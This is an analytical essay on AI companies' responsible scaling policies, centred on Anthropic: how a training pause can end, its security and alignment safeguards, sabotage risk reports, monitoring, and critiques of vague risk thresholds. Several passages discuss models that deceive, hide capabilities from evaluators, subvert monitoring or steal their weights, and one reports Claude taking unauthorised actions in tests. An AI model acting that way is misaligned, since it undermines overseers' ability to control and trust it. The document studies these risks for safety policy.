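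Anderson-Samways and colleagues thought other developers should copy this commitment. Delays can be expensive, and a company that has not prepared for one has another reason to avoid it. But they saw two gaps. Developers might need to rewrite their contracts with businesses that build on their models, since those contracts can include promises about service. Developers also had no arrangement for coordinating with one another. If one company's model passes an important threshold, others may need to stop and check their own. And if only one company pauses, its customers may move to a less careful rival.

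In the 2024 version, Anthropic committed to exercises for scenarios that included a pause in training, and to setting expectations inside the company that pauses might happen. Both are useful, but neither would cover the company's costs during a long pause, and the version has no promise about finances.

### The four exits

A company that has paused under the 2023 policy can resume in any of four ways:

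1. It puts the required safeguards in place, as in branches 1 and 2b.
2. It decides that the test was too conservative and replaces it, as in branch 2a.
3. It amends the policy so that the condition it has not met no longer applies.
4. It invokes the emergency clause, which allows a "substantial loosening" of the restrictions if, for example, a rogue state is scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent.

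The pause ends as soon as the company finishes the safeguards, replaces the test, amends the policy or declares an emergency. When Anthropic said that solving safety problems would unlock further scaling, it was describing only the first of these. The safeguards determine when the pause ends only if the company finishes them before it takes any of the other three steps.

The ways to end a pause differ greatly in the time and work they require. Anthropic expected ASL-4 security alone to require new research and several years of planning. To amend its policy, the company needs approval from its board, which must first consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body. The company must also publish the change before putting it into practice. Replacing a test requires the same approval and an analysis that finds the model harmless. If building the safeguards takes years and the alternatives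 take weeks, a company under commercial pressure will at least consider the alternatives.

Ending a pause by revising the test or the policy can be legitimate. Some tests will trigger on harmless models, and it would be unreasonable to stop training for years because of a badly designed test. People who write rules for systems that nobody has built yet will also get some of those rules wrong. Companies would probably refuse to sign a policy that could not be corrected. But it is often hard to distinguish evidence that a test was too strict from a company's reasons for wishing that it was.

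Anthropic wrote in *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* that it had tried to specify in advance which results would be intolerable, because clear commitments help to resist "production pressures" to relax standards, even if the thresholds are somewhat crude. But Branch 2a lets the company reconsider such a threshold after a model has met it, when those pressures are strongest.

Anthropic began changing its conditions before any pause. In 2024 it turned the autonomy trigger into a checkpoint, a change that branch 2a would have allowed it to make during a pause. None of its models had met the trigger, and Anthropic may well have been right that the trigger was too low. It had already replaced the five placeholder tasks with others without updating the policy, and it later said the policy had been ambiguous about whether an update was required.

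In March 2025 Anthropic removed one of the conditions it would have had to meet before resuming after a pause. According to the record of changes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it dropped the promise to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models of the level below, because dangerous capabilities did not fall naturally into discrete levels. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, which may be a sensible way to organise the work.

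The 2024 version made the safeguards exit easier to use by letting Anthropic rely on interim measures that were quicker or simpler than the full ASL-3 safeguards, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network, provided they gave the same assurance. But if even interim security measures were impossible, Anthropic would now delete the weights, whereas in 2023 it had promised only to consider doing so. It expected deletion to be necessary very rarely. The policy still required a pause, because Anthropic could not train another model at least as capable as the one that needed ASL-3 security until that security was in place.

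Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, and had always said it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He granted that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself. The 2023 text supports his claim about revision, though it described the competitive case as an "extreme emergency" and said that most updates would be incremental. Readers who thought a pause would be unconditional once triggered had overlooked exits that were there from the start, but Anthropic had given them some reason to think it would seldom use those exits.

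The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026, which the company still listed as current in December, sets no fixed testing interval in effective compute and no numerical buffer. In it, Anthropic states that it cannot yet specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic also fixed no test in advance for its November 2026 pause. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei set a period of six weeks and said he could extend it if the company was not satisfied with its safety and security progress by January.

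## Whether safety research is what ends the pause

Amodei postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by those six weeks, from November to January. He had decided that training Anthropic's next generation of models called for "a higher standard of alignment and security" than the company then had, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

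Engineers broadly know how to protect model weights from theft, though doing so against a determined state is very hard. Nobody yet knows how to show that a highly capable model will not try to cause harm. A paused company that lacks only security can therefore resume by hiring engineers, buying equipment and changing how its staff work, while one that lacks evidence about alignment may have to wait for a scientific advance. Research ends the pause only if the company lacks that evidence, and Anthropic's safeguards have so far dealt mostly with theft and misuse.

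### What engineers can build at ASL-3

Almost everything Anthropic required of itself at ASL-3 in 2023 was engineering. It would store sensitive weights centrally, keep an inventory of its development software, use cryptographic signatures to prevent tampering, and search its premises for intruders. Staff would learn about training methods only if their work required it. The company would keep records of an ASL-3 model's inputs and outputs for at least 30 days. If somebody found a dangerous way around the safeguards, Anthropic would aim to fix it within, for example, half the time an attacker would realistically need to do catastrophic harm.

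In October 2024, Anthropic published more detailed plans. More than one person would have to approve access to the weights, and the company would plant fake weights as bait to detect intruders.

None of this requires evidence about what the model would try to do. Anthropic thought in 2023 that an ASL-3 model would probably not survive for long in the real world, and that even simple measures would probably stop it from stealing its own weights. The danger came mainly from people who might steal the model or prompt it into helping them.

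Some research went into these safeguards, such as work on classifiers, models that screen prompts and answers for dangerous content. Testers can check whether a classifier works by attacking it. If experts fail after dozens of hours, that is decent evidence that less skilled attackers will fail too. Testing a model's intentions is harder, for the reasons Hubinger gave, and Anthropic did not have to do it to meet its ASL-3 standard in 2025.

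### The affirmative case at ASL-4

Much of Anthropic's 2023 sketch of ASL-4 was a harder version of the same work. Stealing the model should be prohibitively expensive, even for a state with help from many of the company's employees and from the model itself. Automated systems would watch all use of the model, inside and outside the company, for attempts to cause harm, copy the weights out or change a training run. An alarm would trigger a shutdown. Outside auditors would check that these measures were in place.

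Unlike the others, one item did make research progress the criterion for resuming. To make its affirmative case that a model would not try to undermine its safety measures, Anthropic would need enough progress in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), alignment training (teaching a model to act as its developers intend) and model evaluations. A company with perfect security could still fail to meet this criterion.

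Anthropic expected testing to be difficult because a misaligned ASL-4 model might notice it was being tested and hide what it could do. Testers would therefore have to ask whether the model could undermine the whole evaluation.

### Hubinger's interpretability gate

Hubinger's plan in *RSPs are pauses done right* centers on the same requirement. Companies leave the safety evaluations in their policies unspecified until researchers have worked out how to do what he called understanding-based evaluations. Governments then make those evaluations compulsory.

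To pass, a developer would have to understand its model's inner workings well enough to rule out deceptive alignment, in which a model with aims of its own behaves well because that helps it get through training. If a developer's models became dangerous before anyone could do this, it could not scale further until somebody solved mechanistic interpretability, the problem of working out which computations inside a model produce its behaviour. Hubinger thought this would force "a reroute of resources from scaling to interpretability".

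He offered this as one way things could go well, without claiming it was the most likely. In this scenario, researchers solve the problem before anyone has to write the test into law, and the block is there in case a developer gets ahead of the researchers.

If a policy has not yet specified the safeguards for a capability level, people can interpret the omission in two ways. If it means that nobody may proceed, safety research is the only way to end the pause, apart from changing the rules. If it means that there is no requirement yet, a developer can continue without pausing. Hubinger's plan works only under the first interpretation, and a company under commercial pressure will prefer the second.

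No one could say how long the pause would last. ARC Evals had allowed for an indefinite pause while the basic science caught up. Karnofsky wrote in October 2023 that alignment needed breakthroughs whose timing nobody could predict, and that even decades of hard work might not be enough. If he was right, a company that waited for the missing safeguards might have to rely on its existing models for decades. It is hard to imagine a company choosing that, which is one reason Hubinger wanted governments to impose it.

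### What became of the empty slot

In 2023, Anthropic promised not to train any model past the point at which the ASL-3 tests triggered until it had defined ASL-4 and written tests for the warning signs of ASL-4. The company described its method as "building the airplane while flying it", but if it kept the promise, it would always have written rules for its next model.

At the start of 2025, the reviewer of *RSPs are pauses done right* pointed out that Anthropic still had no ASL-4 requirements. On 31 March, Anthropic withdrew the promise. Less than two months later, it put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect for the first time, and by then the ASL-4 definition would have been due under the old promise.

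Anthropic may have been right that dangerous abilities do not develop in distinct levels. It also retained a weaker promise, to describe the safeguards for each capability threshold before training or deploying a model that reached that threshold. But for AI that could substantially help a state's chemical or biological weapons programme, it wrote only that it expected to need ASL-4 safeguards and planned to specify them later.

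The March 2025 version was more specific about alignment than the sketch. If a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic, the company would write an affirmative case that identified the most pressing risks from misaligned goals and explained how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. The case would cover the model's abilities, evidence about its alignment, and precautions such as monitoring.

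No model ever triggered this requirement. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but admitted that it was becoming harder to be confident about this and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their AI systems will not carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences.

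| Date | Models covered | What the developer has to show | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | ASL-4 models | The models will not try on their own to undermine safety measures strategically or cause a large-scale catastrophe | A guess at a future requirement |
| March 2025 | Models that could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher | The developer has identified the main risks from misaligned goals and reduced them to acceptable levels | A requirement |
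| July 2026 | Models that people rely on heavily, with access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for subterfuge | AI systems will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe | A recommendation to the industry, which Anthropic expects to meet but does not guarantee |

The 2026 standard is stricter than the 2023 one in that a developer should make the argument as soon as catastrophic sabotage becomes plausible. It is looser in that a model can pass even if it would attempt sabotage, as long as it could not get away with it. Such a model would fail the 2023 test. Monitoring, which in 2023 was an addition to the affirmative case, can also now be part of the argument, in "some combination" with restrictions on what models can access, tests of their abilities, and evidence that they are not inclined to deceive or sabotage.

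### Passing the gate without solving alignment

A developer can therefore make the argument without knowing much about what its model would try to do. It can show that the model is too weak to do lasting damage, and Anthropic accepts that early versions of the argument may rely heavily on the model's weakness. Or it can show that people and automated monitors watch the model closely enough to catch sabotage before it becomes irreversible.

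There is nothing underhand about this. A bank that checks its books does not have to prove that every clerk is honest.

Companies were relying on this kind of reasoning by the summer of 2026. OpenAI paused some of its work, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic replied that its own guardrails prevented the sort of misaligned behaviour that might call for such a pause.

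Anthropic then disclosed a pause of its own. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had stopped some of its AI work after Claude took unauthorised actions during tests, and had since resumed most of it "under new safeguards". Anthropic had also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, according to Fortune (2026). Such a block works in much the same way whatever the model is trying to do, and Anthropic did not have to solve alignment before resuming most of the work.

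A company scales to make its models more capable, so each model it trains by relying on the weakness argument brings it closer to a model for which the argument fails.

Monitoring should work for longer, but only while people can trust what they see. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic considered AI systems that can fully automate or dramatically speed up AI research. Such systems might do much of the analysis behind their own risk assessments and be very good at deception. Anthropic recommended that developers then consider whether AI systems had manipulated much of the key evidence. This is close to the situation for which Hubinger wanted his gate. Weakness and monitoring can delay the need for good evidence about alignment, but probably can't remove it.

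### How good a case developers can make so far

Anthropic has tried writing such cases. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the company's summer 2025 models as practice for obligations it might later have under its policy. It found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions the models took on their own would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Karnofsky co-wrote the report, and Hubinger co-wrote an internal review of it.

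Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report expresses only moderate confidence that Claude Opus 4 lacked coherent dangerous goals and that it lacked the ability to carry out complex sabotage undetected. The risk can still be very low, because the model would need both the goals and the ability. If a later model clearly had the ability, the argument for low risk would depend entirely on evidence about its goals.

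Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft and other material for an outside review. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) endorsed the overall conclusion, though the reviewers had concerns about some of the reasoning and evidence. They took many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and said their methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. They also thought that techniques like those in the pilot report would be insufficient once AI systems could subvert evaluations or safeguards. An affirmative case for ASL-4 would have to address such systems.

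By February 2026, Anthropic had written a sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and a wider *Risk Report* (2026). The *Risk Report*'s sabotage argument first gives reasons to expect little trouble: experience with earlier models, the incentives that training creates, and the difficulty of producing a research model that is coherently or subtly misaligned. It then cites the alignment assessment, which led Anthropic to conclude that the model had no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals and only limited misalignment that depended on context.

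This assessment includes positive reasons for thinking that the danger is unlikely, as well as a search that found none. But experience with weaker models is an unreliable guide to stronger ones, and the assessment depends on the quality of its tests. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) broadly agreed that the risk was low. It found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly but could improve the report with further analysis. According to a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur, METR's main concerns were that the model's awareness of being evaluated might weaken the alignment results and that misaligned behaviour might have gone unnoticed.

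The next review, in May, dealt with a different part of the February report, the risk that AI would automate AI research. METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked a possible large speed-up before full automation. It also doubted some of the survey evidence, because its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar questions. The argument covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not Claude Mythos Preview, which was already much stronger. When a case takes months to write and review, it can be out of date by the time anyone relies on it.

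In its next Risk Report, in August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as a cybersecurity blogger noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because models now did too well on its best task-based tests for the scores to be informative.

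That report also disclosed a stronger unreleased system, "Model 2". Anthropic had no plans to release it, but staff were using it and another model "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Holding back a release does little to reduce the risk of sabotage, which Anthropic expects to arise first inside AI companies, where a model might influence how developers train its successors and what evidence they see about its safety. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report but had not.

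In these reports, Anthropic made a reasonable case for the safety of models that were probably too weak to do catastrophic harm on their own, and it became less confident as the models improved. This is roughly what we would expect if much of the argument depended on the models' limited capabilities.

Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, interpretability is one source of evidence among several, not the condition for further scaling that Hubinger described. Anthropic does not have to stop scaling if interpretability falls short. It plans to assess Claude's behaviour and inclinations systematically, "meaningfully" incorporating mechanistic interpretability, and to have people try to fool its auditing methods. Its list of what a strong argument against sabotage will probably contain does not name interpretability, although evidence about a model's inclinations could include it. METR worries about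 models that know they are being tested, the same problem that led Hubinger in 2023 to want evaluations based on understanding.

### Whether a gate moves people into research

Supporters of RSPs expected companies to work hardest on whatever was preventing them from building their next model. According to METR in 2023, a developer with an RSP must succeed at measures such as security and alignment research if it wants to keep scaling past a dangerous point. Anthropic still counts this effect, which it calls a "forcing function", as a past success of its policy. The term means an obligation that gets difficult work done when commercial priorities would otherwise push it aside.

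There is some truth in this, but the effort went into what the policy required at the time. Bowman and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that the policy had until then come into force mainly for risks from human misuse. Staff therefore built classifiers and hardened security. They did not have to produce an affirmative case about alignment before the next model could go ahead, because no model had reached the point at which Anthropic needed one. Requirements can also pull people away from more useful work. Karnofsky said in 2026 that some of the old ones had been distorting Anthropic's safety efforts, and he was glad to see them go.

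In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. It said that falling short would "reflect poorly" on the company, but GovAI points out that the goals are not hard commitments. By April, Anthropic had achieved two of them by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. A company can decide to do either of these things, but it could not sensibly promise to have shown by April that a model would never turn against its developers.

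Anthropic has nevertheless moved many people to safety and security work. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that the company had shifted about 150 product engineers to security work from April 2026. By the end of November, it had also moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Many of the first group came from the teams that handle pretraining and reinforcement learning.

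This looks like the rerouting that Hubinger hoped for, but it happened after Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitment to pause. The company evidently did not need a written gate to do it, although an earlier gate might have helped make it willing. The figures combine alignment with security, monitoring and safeguards, so they do not show how many people went into research. Adding researchers also does not guarantee that an unsolved problem will be solved on schedule.

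### Whether a pause would slow its own exit

If safety research is what ends a pause, it matters whether researchers can do it without the models that the pause would prevent. When ARC Evals set out the case for RSPs, it described readers who believed that developers had to keep building more advanced systems to understand the threats. These readers have a point, because a model that can't tell a test from real use is a poor subject for studying models that can.

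This objection is stronger against a pause that starts early than against one that starts at a capability threshold. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would stop just after a model met a test for the next level, and its researchers would still have that model to study. The policy allowed for internal research on ASL-3 models, provided that the company logged it and watched for abnormal activity. Researchers can also create the problem they want to study. In 2023 Hubinger was working on "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to be misaligned so that researchers can study the results. A pause would begin to slow research only once researchers had learned most of what they could from existing models, and in 2023 Karnofsky thought that was a long way off.

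A more ambitious version of the objection is that stronger models will do the alignment research themselves. Anthropic suggested in 2023 that models at higher safety levels might help prevent catastrophic risks. If AI is about to make alignment research many times faster, pausing just before that point could be a serious mistake. But a developer that kept going would be relying on research by systems whose alignment was still in doubt, and those systems would speed up capabilities research too.

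Amodei's proposals of November 2026 deal with part of this problem. He suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version, Nolan reported. The wait would give researchers some time to examine a model before it influenced its successor.

Anthropic also argues that a developer that pauses alone will fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. This argument depends on competitors continuing, so it would not apply if everyone paused. Anthropic seems to accept this. It wrote in a June 2026 report, quoted in Blogshop's *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development*, that it would be good for the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause frontier development so that alignment research could keep up. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026)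 called for slower progress in capabilities for much the same reason. It would be odd for them to want a general slowdown if they believed that stronger models mattered more to alignment research than time did.

### Six weeks or many years

People who want a slowdown also disagree about how much time the research needs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that with the right choices, people can make the risks of AI very small. He thinks AI can be built safely and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He rejects a full halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

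Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), arguing that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He does not think that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even with the companies' "nebulous" plans to use AI to speed up the work. He would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown.

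Lifland and Amodei are partly talking about different systems. Lifland means AI far beyond human ability, whereas Amodei was deciding when to train one more generation of Claude. In six weeks, Anthropic can tighten its security and improve how it trains that generation, and it may well get a better-behaved model. But nothing in its own reports suggests it could also produce evidence strong enough to rule out deception by a model capable of subverting its tests. So whatever standard of alignment Amodei hopes to reach by January must fall well short of the affirmative case Anthropic sketched in 2023.

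## Whether the resumption criteria are too vague

Amodei has not published a test for the standard that Anthropic is supposed to reach by January, so outsiders will have to trust the company's own account of whether it has met the standard. Critics have complained about criteria like this since the first RSPs appeared. They say that developers never state how much risk is acceptable, that words such as "unlikely" can mean almost anything, that nobody has defined the safeguards for the most dangerous models, and that companies do not specify how long a pause would last or what evidence would end it.

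### How much risk is acceptable

Siméon Campos of SaferAI, a French risk-management nonprofit, wrote the most thorough critique in October 2023. He had spent several months studying safety rules in dangerous industries, mainly nuclear power, and was helping to draft European and international standards for AI. He argued that whoever creates a risk in those industries has to show that it is below a level set in advance, and that anyone who doesn't understand their own system well enough to show this has failed.

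ARC Evals and Anthropic had not fixed a level. They had gone straight to the symptoms of risk, such as a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, without estimating how likely a catastrophe would then be. Campos set ARC Evals' components beside ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general guidelines for managing risk:

| ARC Evals' component | What ISO 31000 asks for | What Campos found missing from RSPs |
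|---|---|---|
| Limits | The organisation states how much risk it may take, and how it will measure likelihood and consequences | A reason to believe that a model is safe if it stays under the limits |
| Protections and evaluation | It analyses the sources, likelihood and consequences of each risk, and compares the result with its criteria | A systematic search for risks, including those that arise when several capabilities combine |
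| Response | It chooses how to treat each risk, and one option is to stop the activity | A level of risk that the safeguards have to achieve |
| Accountability | It monitors the process and reports to the people concerned | Reports to the people at risk before the company takes the risk |

He thought ISO 31000 was a low bar, and reported that risk experts from the medical device industry considered standards of this kind extremely weak. The standard also lets each organisation choose its own criteria, so a company could comply while putting other people's lives at risk, though it would have to write down how large that risk was.

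Nuclear regulators set numerical limits on acceptable risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants reactor designs with a calculated frequency of core damage of no more than once in 10,000 years. American utilities ask for once in 100,000 years, and Campos noted that the best plants now running achieve about once in a million. Engineers calculate this frequency by estimating how often each part fails and how the failures could combine. When they began, there had been too few accidents to tell whether to expect one every decade or every thousand years, and Campos thought AI developers could begin from similar ignorance.

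An obvious reply is that engineers understand reactors far better than anyone understands a language model. Campos made this point himself, but concluded that a company that cannot estimate a risk cannot claim to have it under control. He seems right about that, but a number wouldn't necessarily improve the company's decisions, since the company could choose assumptions that put the estimate under the limit. A made-up estimate of 1 in 10,000 might also reassure people more than an admission that the risk is unknown.

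Campos proposed a forecasting exercise that would take the estimate out of the company's hands. An independent body would choose a panel of forecasters, risk managers and AI risk experts who represented a range of views and had no conflicts of interest. For a system at ASL-3, the panel would estimate:

- the chance each year that China, Russia, North Korea, Saudi Arabia or Iran steals it;
- the chance, after a theft, that it leaks or that somebody uses it for biological weapons or large-scale cyberattacks;
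- the chance of a catastrophic accident before the tests for ASL-4 trigger;
- the chance each year that somebody misuses it to cause a catastrophe.

The panel would publish its methods and any results that were safe to release. Campos had already informally polled forecasters and safety researchers he knew on the annual probability that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, and reported answers well above 1% and as high as 5%. Experience since then can't show whether they were right, because even a 5% annual risk would have left a 93% chance of surviving the year and a half after Anthropic began using ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

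A proper panel would have shown how much informed people disagreed, even if it had not produced a better estimate. If half of them said 1 in 100 and the other half said 1 in a million, that disagreement alone would be a reason not to call the safeguards sufficient.

Anderson-Samways and colleagues also proposed numerical thresholds. In one of their examples, a model counts as ASL-3 if its risk before any safeguards exceeds 1 in a million a year, and as ASL-4 if that risk exceeds 1 in 10,000 a year. A company can use these thresholds to decide when it needs stronger safeguards. To decide when a pause may end, it also needs a limit on the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

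Anthropic had defined how bad an event must be to count as a catastrophe, but not what probability of one is acceptable. In October 2024, it promised safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels", but nobody can apply that standard without knowing what level is acceptable.

Hubinger agreed with Campos that existing RSPs were insufficient, which is why he found Campos's critique frustrating. He thought their real disagreement was about politics. He believed that putting RSPs into law early would make stricter laws easier to pass later, and expected many more chances to legislate as AI became more important to the economy. Campos thought there might be too little time for that. Campos also expected politicians to prefer a weak version, since it would let them believe they could have safety without giving up any progress.

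Hubinger concedes that the policies were inadequate but defends them as a first draft. That defence was reasonable in 2023, when a legislature might have written a better version. By 2026 Hubinger considered the necessary regulation extremely unlikely, so people have to judge the policies as they stand.

### What "unlikely" means

In 2023, Anthropic wrote that an ASL-3 model would be "unlikely to be able to persist in the real world" on its own. Campos asked whether that meant 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. He found the first two figures alarming and doubted that Anthropic could show the chance was below 1 in 1,000. If a company calls a disaster unlikely and it happens, nobody can tell whether the company managed the risk badly or was very unlucky.

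Vague wording is especially harmful in a condition for resuming. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic needed security that made theft by non-state attackers "unlikely" and theft by states impossible "without significant expense". China might accept an expense that would deter North Korea. One participant in the online debate suggested naming an amount in dollars and treating the condition as met once the security has withstood a stated effort by a named independent team.

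Criteria can also be precise without stating a probability. ARC Evals had described a dangerous level of biological ability as one at which most people with any life sciences degree could do about as well with the model's help as specialists with PhDs could do without AI. Researchers could test that in a controlled trial, but ARC Evals hadn't explained what risk the threshold represented. Campos asked why it had to be most degree holders, and whether it would be fine if only a tenth could build a weapon.

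Developers can fairly answer that they use vague words because their knowledge is vague. A company that wrote "1 in 1,000" without evidence would only be pretending to be precise. But it could still give a range such as "between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100", which leaves room for a great deal of uncertainty and is much more informative than "unlikely".

### Levels that nobody had defined

Anthropic said it left ASL-4 and higher levels undefined in 2023 because it expected any definition to go out of date soon. The highest biosafety levels deal with germs that already exist, whereas the higher ASLs would deal with systems that nobody had built.

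A defender of the policy argued online that writing specific tests for every danger was an open research problem, and doubted that the critics could write much better commitments. One critic, who used the name Akash, thought he could improve on Anthropic's within a week or two with the help of a few advisers. He admitted that the company might find his version too burdensome to sign.

Another commenter proposed filling the gap without solving the research problem. Developers would set "unreasonably conservative" defaults immediately and relax one only after outside reviewers had accepted a compelling argument for doing so. The commenter feared that developers who waited until a dangerous model was nearly finished would choose the strictest standard they could already meet.

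Hubinger answered that any definition written so early would be easy to game, since researchers had no robust measure of how well they understood a model. This is a good argument against writing tests too soon. It is weaker against a strict rule that, by default, nobody trains a model above a certain level, because there is then no test to game, and a company that wants to continue has to argue publicly for changing the rule.

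In February 2026, Anthropic described the temptation the commenter had in mind. It could have defined the ASL-4 and ASL-5 safeguards to make compliance easy, but thought this would undermine the intended spirit of its policy. The more demanding safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place. The research institute RAND had judged its own highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic therefore separated its recommendations for the whole industry from its own plans, which it described as "difficult but still achievable".

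That was more candid than quietly weakening the standard while keeping its name. But the commenter's prediction was close to correct, because Anthropic's own plans now include only what it believes it can achieve.

### What starts a pause and what ends it

Akash complained in October 2023 that Anthropic's policy left it unclear when the company would pause and when it would resume. Hubinger replied that the conditions were plain. Akash gave an invented example of the kind of criteria he wanted, in which a company stops scaling if its model scores above 20 on one test for deception and resumes only when the model scores below 10 on a more conservative test.

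Anthropic's 2023 document supports Hubinger's view of the restart at ASL-3. Training could resume once the containment measures were in place, and the company had written those measures down. Its list of security measures was only a summary, and Anthropic promised a fuller one later, but an auditor could have checked compliance with much of it.

For ASL-4, the same rule gives only the order of the steps. Anthropic would write the definition, meet it, and then resume. Akash was right that nobody could tell from this what the company would have to achieve.

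He was also partly right that the criteria for starting a pause were vague. The autonomy tests had a pass mark, but for biological weapons Anthropic could say only that it was checking whether a model's help "significantly enables catastrophic misuse".

A participant in a related discussion called the ASL-4 section a sensible IOU, since nobody could see far enough ahead to write the rules. A critic replied that Anthropic could fulfill it with a blog post, because the company had promised to describe ASL-4 and how it would test for it, but not to solve any particular problem in alignment.

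The critic also doubted that the security requirements would ever stop Anthropic, because it could complete its checklist and go on scaling. The critic became slightly less sure after a prediction market put the chance that the company would pause for at least a month over its security commitments at 35%. The defender replied that a company that finishes its safeguards early never has to pause, which gives it a reason to do so. Both were describing a rule that was clearest about work engineers already knew how to do and hardly constrained the work that might have delayed the company for years.

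Neither side could point to a stated length for a pause. A deadline would defeat the purpose of a conditional pause, but the commenter who wanted strict defaults also wanted companies to say in writing that a pause might last for years and under what circumstances it might. Otherwise, people inside a company could treat the length of a long pause as proof that the rule was mistaken.

### The ideal policy and the policies companies adopt

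Akash thought supporters of RSPs argued for the idea by describing an ideal policy with precise tests and firm consequences, but responded to criticism of the policies companies had actually written by saying these were early versions. He worried that politicians would hear about the ideal and give companies credit for it.

Campos made a similar complaint. ARC Evals' framework could in theory be demanding, but a company could make weak commitments within it and still have a "responsible scaling policy". He wanted to rename the policies "voluntary safety commitments", partly because the existing name assumes that scaling will continue. He challenged people who promised that later versions would be more ambitious to name an industry that had tightened its rules that much within five years. Aviation had done it, but over decades and after many crashes.

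Hubinger replied that he was deliberately describing a good outcome. Supporters can reasonably do that, but they should explain just as clearly how far existing policies are from it, which Akash thought the early posts on RSPs had not done.

Anthropic's first major revision, released in October 2024, made the policy vaguer. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI complained that the company had replaced precise definitions with general descriptions and was asking people to trust it. He had expected the policy to become more specific as Anthropic learned more. A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* called the new version "almost maximally flexible", with practically nothing settled in advance, and asked why the company needed more freedom after a year of gathering more evidence.

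Another reader agreed that the policy had become vaguer, but thought Papadatos had judged the old version too generously, because its definitions had never been very precise and even its autonomy tasks were only placeholders.

### Grades from outside

At the end of October 2023, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge scored companies' safety policies against a list of best practices. Its *AI Safety Policies* gave Amazon 58% and Anthropic 82%, with particular praise for Anthropic's section on responsible scaling.

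SaferAI has been much harsher. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (July 2025) reported SaferAI's finding that no company was close to having strong risk management, including those that stress safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) then graded twelve companies' policies for SaferAI on 65 criteria. Scores ran from 0% for not mentioning a practice to 100% for meeting the highest standard, and firm promises earned more than phrases such as "we may consider". Anthropic came first with 34%, ahead of OpenAI with 33% and Google DeepMind with 20%. The median was 18%, and every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate.

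Anthropic's scores of 82% and 34% were measured against different standards, so the fall does not mean that its policy got worse. LCFI judged AI companies against best practices for AI companies, while SaferAI compared them with industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

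The result also does not independently confirm what Campos wrote in 2023, because he is one of the paper's authors and its criteria come from a risk management framework that he and others published in 2025. A grader who believes that companies should state a risk tolerance will mark down those that do not. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped to write the policy of G42, an AI company that came third with 24%.

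Their comparison between companies is more informative. A company that copied the best provision on each criterion from its rivals would score 54%, three times the median. Much of the vagueness is therefore avoidable, because somebody in the industry has already written something clearer. Such a company would score 75% on governance, including who decides and who audits, but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. Developers could evidently be much clearer about who makes decisions, but they may not yet know how to state and defend an acceptable level of risk.

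These grades are based on what companies wrote, so a company can score well with a clearly stated threshold that is far too high. For Anthropic, they apply to the May 2025 policy, not the 2026 rewrite.

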